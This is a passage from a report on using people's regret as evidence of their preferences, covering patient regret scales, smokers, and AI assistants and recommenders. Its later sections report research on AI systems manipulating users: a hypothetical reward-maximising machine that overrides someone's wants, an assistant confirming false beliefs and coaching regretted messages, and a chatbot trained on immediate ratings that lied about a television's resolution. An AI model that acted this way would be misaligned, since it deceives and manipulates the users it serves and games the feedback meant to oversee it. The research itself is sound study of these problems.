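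This experiment shows the effect of learning more clearly than the surveys of smokers can, because participants were chosen at random to receive the information. It also shows that reported regret is unstable, since a few numbers on a screen can raise it. The better-informed answers are probably a better guide to what people prefer, but not to whether they chose badly given what they knew, unless the information was easy to find at the time.

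### Five statements for patients

Many medical researchers measure patients' regret about their treatment choices with the Decision Regret Scale, which Jamie Brehaut and colleagues published in 2003. Patients rate how far they agree with five statements: that the decision was right, that they regret the choice, that they would choose the same again, that the choice did them a lot of harm and that the decision was wise. Each answer becomes a number from 0 (no regret) to 100, in steps of 25, and the score is the average.

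Scores are usually low, and a 2016 systematic review by Becerra Pérez and colleagues found an average of about 16 across studies. The same score can mean different things, so a low average doesn't show that most patients get the treatment they want. Two men who have had surgery for prostate cancer might get the same score even though one was left incontinent but stands by his decision, and the other recovered well but isn't quite sure that he chose correctly.

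| Statement | First man | Second man |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | Strongly agrees: 0 | Agrees: 25 |
| He regrets the choice | Strongly disagrees: 0 | Disagrees: 25 |
| He would choose the same again | Strongly agrees: 0 | Agrees: 25 |
| The choice did him a lot of harm | Strongly agrees: 100 | Strongly disagrees: 0 |
| The decision was wise | Strongly agrees: 0 | Agrees: 25 |
| Score | 20 | 20 |

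The first man reports a bad outcome but no regret about the decision, while the second has mild doubts about the decision but no complaint about the outcome. So despite its name, the scale partly measures how the treatment turned out.

Connolly and Reb had criticised this kind of mixture in a 2005 article on cancer decisions. They distinguished regret about the outcome, the option chosen and the way the patient chose it. A woman may be glad she had a mastectomy but wish she had asked for a second opinion, while another who decided carefully may wish she had picked the other treatment. Joseph-Williams and colleagues made a similar criticism in 2011, after reviewing the questionnaires used to measure regret. The five answers tend to rise and fall together, so the average is a convenient summary. But because of outcome bias, a patient in pain may rate everything connected with her treatment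 poorly, including the decision.

Regret about the option is the most useful of the three for inferring preferences, because it shows what the patient would rather have had. Regret about the process is close to self-blame, but it doesn't show which treatment she wanted, since she might have chosen the same operation even if she had asked for the second opinion.

Patients also seldom learn what the other treatment would have done for them, so they have less to regret, like the man who never hears the winning lottery number. And the scale can't measure regret in patients who died before the researchers could ask.

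### Glad of the life one got

Another reason to doubt a low score is that people adapt. They find new pleasures, stop noticing old ones and come to love people they would never have met otherwise. In "'I'll Be Glad I Did It' Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires" (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman asks when a person's later gladness is a reason to do something. Sometimes it seems to be an excellent reason. For example, Harman had to choose between working on her paper and going to a film, and realised she would be glad the next day if she worked and sorry if she didn't.

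In other cases the same reasoning goes wrong. Harman considers parents who could have their deaf baby treated so that he would hear. They can foresee that if they decline, he will have a good life in which his deafness plays a large part, and that they will love him as he is and be glad they didn't change him. Harman thinks this later preference could be perfectly reasonable and still not show that they should decline. She argues similarly about a teenage girl who has a baby when she should have waited. As a mother, the girl can't wish her child had never existed, but this doesn't make her earlier decision a good one.

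Harman rejects a principle about desire that resembles a well-known principle about belief. Someone who knows that better evidence will lead her to believe something tomorrow should generally believe it today. The parents' later preference, by contrast, comes from an attachment that they will have only because of what they chose, and it may contain no new information about which choice was better beforehand.

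Other philosophers disagree about what such gladness commits a person to. In *The View from Here* (2013), R. Jay Wallace argues that being deeply attached to someone also commits us to affirming what was necessary for that person to exist. The young mother may therefore be unable to regret her decision all things considered, even though it was unjustified when she made it. In "Retrospection" (2016), Kieran Setiya argues that it can be rational to be glad of a mistake even when no person's existence depended on it, because someone who made a worse choice can know her actual life in rich detail but the better life she missed only in outline.

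On all these views, a person can truthfully say both "I wouldn't have it any other way" and "I shouldn't have done it". The Decision Regret Scale has items on whether patients would choose the same again and whether the decision was right, so it could in principle distinguish the two judgments, but averaging the answers hides the difference.

If people tend to adapt to whatever they chose, a lack of regret is very weak evidence that they chose well, but regret that persists can still be informative. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of patients who chose badly later express regret, as do 10% of those who chose well, and that bad and good choices are equally common. A patient who expresses regret then has a 67% chance of having chosen badly. A patient who expresses none still has a 47% chance (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9)), only slightly below the 50% chance before she was asked.

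This somewhat strengthens the case against smoking. Smokers have had decades to come to terms with their habit, and Nayak and colleagues cite research showing that many try to justify it, for example by saying that non-smokers also get lung cancer. Yet most still wish they had never started. We would expect adaptation to lower the share of smokers who regret starting, so it can't explain why that share is so high.

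### Questions that could tell the explanations apart

A better survey would replace "if you had to do it over again" with questions that say what the person takes back with her. For a smoker who regrets starting, three would do much of the work:

1. Would you have started if you could choose again knowing only what you knew then?
2. Would you have started if you had known the risks that you know now, but had still wanted what you wanted then?
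3. If smoking had done you no harm so far, would you still wish you hadn't started?

Suppose she can answer them accurately. The second question is about the risks that smokers in general face, not what has happened to her.

| Why she regrets starting | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She thought it was wrong and gave in | No | No | Yes |
| She has learned the risks since | Yes | No | Yes |
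| She knew the risks and was unlucky | Yes | Yes | No |
| She no longer wants what she wanted then | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each explanation gives a different pattern. Only the first row is decision regret in the strict sense, though an observer can also learn from the second what she would have chosen with better information. With small changes, the questions work for savers. A woman who wishes she had saved more could say whether she would still wish it if she had kept her job, and what she would have been willing to go without.

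Smokers may find these questions hard. Someone who knows how addictive cigarettes are may be unable to imagine not knowing it, and few people remember exactly what they wanted at fifteen. Answers given at the time are better evidence. Researchers could ask people at 40 how likely they think they are to lose their jobs, then ask them at 65 whether they regret not saving more. Those who regret it made an error of belief if they had underestimated the risk, but not if they had judged it correctly and were unlucky. Following young smokers in the same way would show whether those who want to quit today say at 50 that they wanted to all along.

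Because patients can adapt to whichever treatment they had, researchers need to compare patients who chose differently. If patients who had surgery and similar patients who had radiotherapy are equally glad of their choices, their gladness doesn't show which treatment people in that position should want. If one group is much less content, the difference is more informative, provided that the groups were alike beforehand. Researchers could also ask each patient what she would advise a stranger with the same illness and priorities to do. She isn't attached to the stranger's future life, so her advice may be closer to a judgement of the decision, although knowing how her own treatment turned out may still influence it.

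## Records of use: regret after following AI systems and recommenders

Many people now use AI systems and recommenders to help them make decisions, such as which television to buy or how to end a relationship. When someone regrets such a decision, her regret may be evidence of what she wanted and of whether the system helped her get it.

### When a machine overrides what someone wants

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a program that shows people manipulative adverts, records their purchases and infers that they like the products. A planner–reward pair can represent this situation without implying that people like the products, because a policy includes how a person acts when manipulated. They define a machine as *overriding* a person's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her own policy leads to high computed regret.

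Suppose the lottery player cares only about money and usually walks past the shop. One day she sees an advert on her phone, goes in and buys a ticket. The purchase has a computed regret of 1, so the advert overrode her reward function, at least a little. An advert for a shop that sells the same groceries for less would have lowered her regret instead.

Her purchase would also make sense if she were perfectly rational and the advert changed what she wanted from money to tickets. Buying would then involve no regret, and the advert would not have overridden anything she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann think a reasonable prior would make that explanation very unlikely. If she later says "I can't believe I fell for that", an observer who trusts regret has another reason to reject it.

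They also point out that the definition has no natural zero. Suppose she buys a ticket on impulse every week without seeing an advert, and an assistant on her phone could talk her out of it but doesn't. She loses 1 each time, as she did after the advert, so by this definition the silent assistant has also overridden her reward function. In general, a machine that fails to make someone fully rational counts as overriding her. An observer could instead compare her choices with what she would have chosen without the machine, but would then have to decide what "without" means for an assistant she has used for years.

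A machine could take complete control of a person and force her to pursue her own goals perfectly, leaving her with no regret. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

They expect a machine that maximises its estimate of someone's reward to override her even when it is nearly certain what she wants. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.99 to her ordinary reward function. It gives the other 0.01 to one that matches the ordinary function unless the machine changes her behaviour, after which she truly wants to press a button all day. In this invented example, leaving her alone is worth 10 either way. Making her press the button is worth 5 under the ordinary function and 1,000 under the unlikely one, so its expected value is

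0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 14.95.

The machine therefore makes her press the button, although pressing it will almost certainly halve what she gets. We can't count on her to complain, because the machine has changed her policy, which includes what she says.

### Regret that people report to an assistant

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for people whom an AI assistant had led to act against their own values. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

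They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers or her actions don't fit her values. In one of their examples, someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time asks an assistant to write her public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment doesn't express her position, her action conflicts with her values, even though she understood the plan and judged it by her own standards.

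Because transcripts rarely show what someone values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, such as whether a person had handed her decisions over to the assistant. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated that potential in the rest from none to severe. When the rating was moderate or severe, the model also checked for signs that the distortion had happened. These included regret ("I can't believe I listened to what you said") and resentment for actions and value judgements, and acting on a false belief for beliefs.

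| What the assistant distorted | Share of conversations with signs that it happened | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.048% | 720 |
| Actions | 0.018% | 270 |
| Value judgements | None detected | 0 |

These shares are small, but they can amount to many conversations. Sharma and colleagues use a round figure of 100 million conversations a day for illustration, and 0.018% of that would be 18,000 a day.

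Sharma and colleagues treat expressed regret as a sign that someone has acted against her values, which is close to the assumption that Armstrong proposed. Their summary of about 50 such cases makes this plausible. People sent romantic partners, relatives and former partners messages that the assistant had written or coached, then said things like "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me". Regret that comes before a reply can't be a reaction to the reply. The quoted phrases are illustrations and may not be exact quotations.

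But many of these messages led to rejection, blocking or a worse quarrel. A woman whose former partner has blocked her may regret a message that was a reasonable attempt at peace. If he had answered warmly, she might never have gone back to complain, even if the message was just as unlike her. So the classifier's cases probably include too many sound decisions with bad results and too few bad decisions that worked out.

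People who had adopted false beliefs showed less regret. In the summary of these cases, most still believed the conspiracy theories or other distortions that the assistant had confirmed, even though the consequences included lost money and damaged relationships. An observer who searched only for regret would have missed these people. The classifier could find them without information about their values because it compared their beliefs with the facts.

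Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time. A user may follow the assistant's advice, regret it a month later and never mention it, or mention it only in a new conversation. The user may also never realise that they acted against their values. The researchers therefore think their rates are probably lower bounds.

This depends on the classifier raising few false alarms. The detailed analysis of action distortion covers 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. If the classifier wrongly flagged actual distortion in one in fifty of these, it would produce about 260 false cases, almost as many as the 270 in the table. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

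Signs of actual distortion were more common among people who treated the assistant as an authority or had become emotionally attached to it. These people may follow its advice more often, but they may also be more likely to come back and tell it what happened.

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which someone had actually adopted a false belief. The share was much lower than average where the model found actual distortion of actions or value judgements. This lower share is partly a result of the method, because the model often identified these cases by the users' regret, and someone who regrets taking an assistant's advice is unlikely to give it a thumbs up.

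The higher ratings are more informative because they suggest that people often like advice when they get it, whether or not they would approve of it later. But nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer, and some may sincerely want to leave decisions to someone else.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a learned score of the kind developers use to train assistants, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. When they used the score to choose among up to 32 replies to each prompt, the rate of disempowering replies changed little.

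### Asking again after the consequences

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose asking people to judge a chatbot only after they have consulted it, made a decision and seen a simulation of what follows.

Let s be the true state of the world, and z the person's state of mind after the conversation. If she gives her rating immediately, she must predict the outcome using b(s | z), her beliefs about the world. The chatbot has just influenced those beliefs, so it can improve its rating by making her too optimistic. In the hindsight method, a separate model of the world, which doesn't take the conversation as input, supplies s. That model may be inaccurate, but the chatbot can't influence it, so the chatbot has no incentive to mislead her about the outcome.

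The simulation also has to run for long enough. Suppose each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and rewards lie within a range of width D. Liang and colleagues show that stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) × D / (1 − γ).

If γ = 0.9 and D = 1, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 3.1 after 10 steps and about 0.05 after 50. A rating collected the next morning may therefore miss most of the consequences of choosing a career, but perhaps not of choosing a film.

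In their main experiment, the chatbot knows features of three products that the customer can't see. One customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, but its resolution isn't specified. The researchers score a purchase as −1 if it doesn't meet the customer's requirement. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so C scores 1 and A scores 0.77. Buying nothing scores 0. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that B had 8K, and the simulated customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

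This happened often enough to show in the averages. With one training method, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' purchases averaged −0.71. With hindsight training, the average rating fell to 0.41 and the average for purchases rose to 0.18.

Those customers were simulated, but Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people and gave each one a shopping task with a requirement. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with hindsight. Everyone rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, while people who had bought nothing got no new information. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used returns to measure regret.

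| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' first ratings hardly differ, so an observer who had only those would have thought the chatbots equally helpful. The difference appears in later ratings and returns. But people were judging by requirements they had been assigned, as in Knox and colleagues' delivery game.

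Most of these returns probably don't express decision regret in the strict sense. A woman who chose option B after the chatbot falsely told her it had 8K made a sensible choice given what she believed. Her return corrects for the lie and is evidence of what she wanted from a television, but it doesn't show that she reasons badly. Hindsight is useful here because it removes a false belief she held when she chose.

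Hindsight corrects only the false beliefs that the result exposes. In a case that Liang and colleagues present as a failure, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A costs $950 and option B costs $770, and both have adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight says that only A has them, so the customer buys A. She finds that the racks adjust and has no reason to return it, although she has overpaid by $180. Like Bob, whose employment agency kept him from learning about better jobs, she has lost something without regretting it. People in the user study who bought nothing were in a similar position, because nobody told them whether the chatbot had put them off a product they would have liked.

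A judge with hindsight can also credit or blame a chatbot for luck. Luck mattered little in this shop, because a product either had the required feature or didn't. Suppose instead that a traveller has a 5% chance of losing 1,000 and can insure against it for 10. Insurance saves her 50 − 10 = 40 on average, so a good chatbot should recommend it. But in 95% of simulations nothing goes wrong, and she ends up 10 better off without insurance. A judge who sees one simulated result for each piece of advice, and always prefers the better result, will favour the bad advice 95% of the time.

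As with Knox and colleagues' gamble and safe option, more comparisons of this kind wouldn't help. A judge could instead look at a hundred simulated futures for each piece of advice, about five of which would include the loss. Simulation has this advantage over real experience because a person who looks back on her own choice sees only one result.

### What undoing a decision can show

People can return a television that a machine led them to buy, cancel a booking that an AI agent made for them, or restore a paragraph that it deleted. An observer could use such reversals as evidence of their preferences, much as the shopkeeper's offer of a refund might have helped to explain why the lottery player bought her ticket.

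Reversing a decision can cost money, so a reversal can show a preference in dollars, while expressed regret has no unit. If a woman pays a $50 fee to return a $1,010 television, she would rather have $960 than the television. If she keeps it, she may value it at more than $960, but she may also have forgotten the deadline or not noticed anything wrong. So a reversal is usually stronger evidence than the lack of one.

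When an AI agent acted on its own, the observer also has to separate regret about the agent's action from regret about the decision to delegate. Suppose a man gives an agent 100 tasks and reverses five of its actions. The reversals suggest that he preferred things as they were in those five cases, but not that he was wrong to use the agent, since the other 95 tasks may have saved him hours.

### Videos people wish they hadn't watched

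Researchers who study recommender systems often use "regret" for the reward that a platform loses while it tries different options to find the best one. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) instead uses the word for what a user loses when the option she chose turns out worse than one she passed up, which is outcome regret in this report's terms. The paper notes that few studies take this approach.

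Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to use a browser extension to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. According to its *YouTube Regrets Report* (2021), 37,380 people took part and flagged 3,362 videos between July 2020 and May 2021. The Mac Observer's *YouTube Regrets* lists the most frequent categories as misinformation, violent or graphic content, hate speech, and spam or scams, and adds that 71% of the reports concerned videos that YouTube had recommended.

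Most of these complaints seem to be about the content. Someone who clicks on an ordinary-looking title and finds a scam has learned something unpleasant about the video, but she may have had no reason to avoid it. But Mozilla deliberately avoided a strict definition of regret in *YouTube Regrets*, so some volunteers may have been reporting their own poor choices. The 71% doesn't by itself show that recommendations were worse than videos people found for themselves, because the comparison also depends on how much of their viewing came from recommendations. Volunteers also flagged fewer than one video per ten people, and it isn't clear whether those who flagged nothing had no regrets or didn't report them.

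*You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, a study of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, compares complaints with engagement.

 

*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) analyses data in which people watched about as much of the videos they reported as unwanted as of the videos they didn't report. An observer who treated watching as a sign of wanting would have missed nearly all of these complaints. These reports again concern the content, and a report isn't quite the same as regret, since someone may report a video to protect other people. The absence of a report shows little, because over 95% of users reported fewer than 1% of the videos they watched. About 8% of users reported a video they had already watched once without reporting it. They may have disliked it the first time too, or just not wanted to see it again.

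*Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring regret about the decision to watch. The researchers followed 21 people aged 18 to 33, mostly undergraduates, for a week and collected surveys about 1,445 social media sessions. Regret depended more on the gap between the time people intended to spend and the time they spent than on session length. The gap had a coefficient of 0.76 in their model, compared with 0.36 for length. When the model included both, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18.

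People seem to have mainly regretted scrolling for longer than they had meant to. They also regretted sessions more at night and after using productivity apps, when scrolling was more likely to replace sleep or work. A platform that measures success by minutes of use would rate a forty-minute session above the five minutes a user had planned, although the user may regret the other thirty-five.

Ahmed and colleagues review earlier studies with similar results. In one, people rarely regretted sending messages or posting, but often regretted scrolling through a feed. In another, which used more than 34,000 screenshots, regret was highest when people strayed from what they had opened the app to do, including when recommendations distracted them. In these cases, the decision to stay is hard to separate from the content, because the feed keeps giving people new reasons to stay.

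Ahmed and colleagues could partly predict regret before a session began. Given two sessions by the same person, one regretted more than usual and one less, their model identified the more regretted one about 73% of the time from phone data such as the hour and the previous app. Adding smartwatch data raised this to 74%. Luck in the feed's content can't explain the predictable part, since the phone recorded these data before the feed appeared. Some of the regret therefore seems to be about opening the app at that moment, although people may also feel worse about everything they do late at night.

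It is less certain how much the gap matters, because people described their intentions in surveys after each session. Someone who regretted scrolling for forty minutes may have wrongly remembered planning to scroll for only five. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking people about their plans when they open the app, but would still have to decide whether the plan or the scrolling was the mistake. People may be glad they broke a plan, for example if they meant to check one message and spent an hour talking to an old friend.
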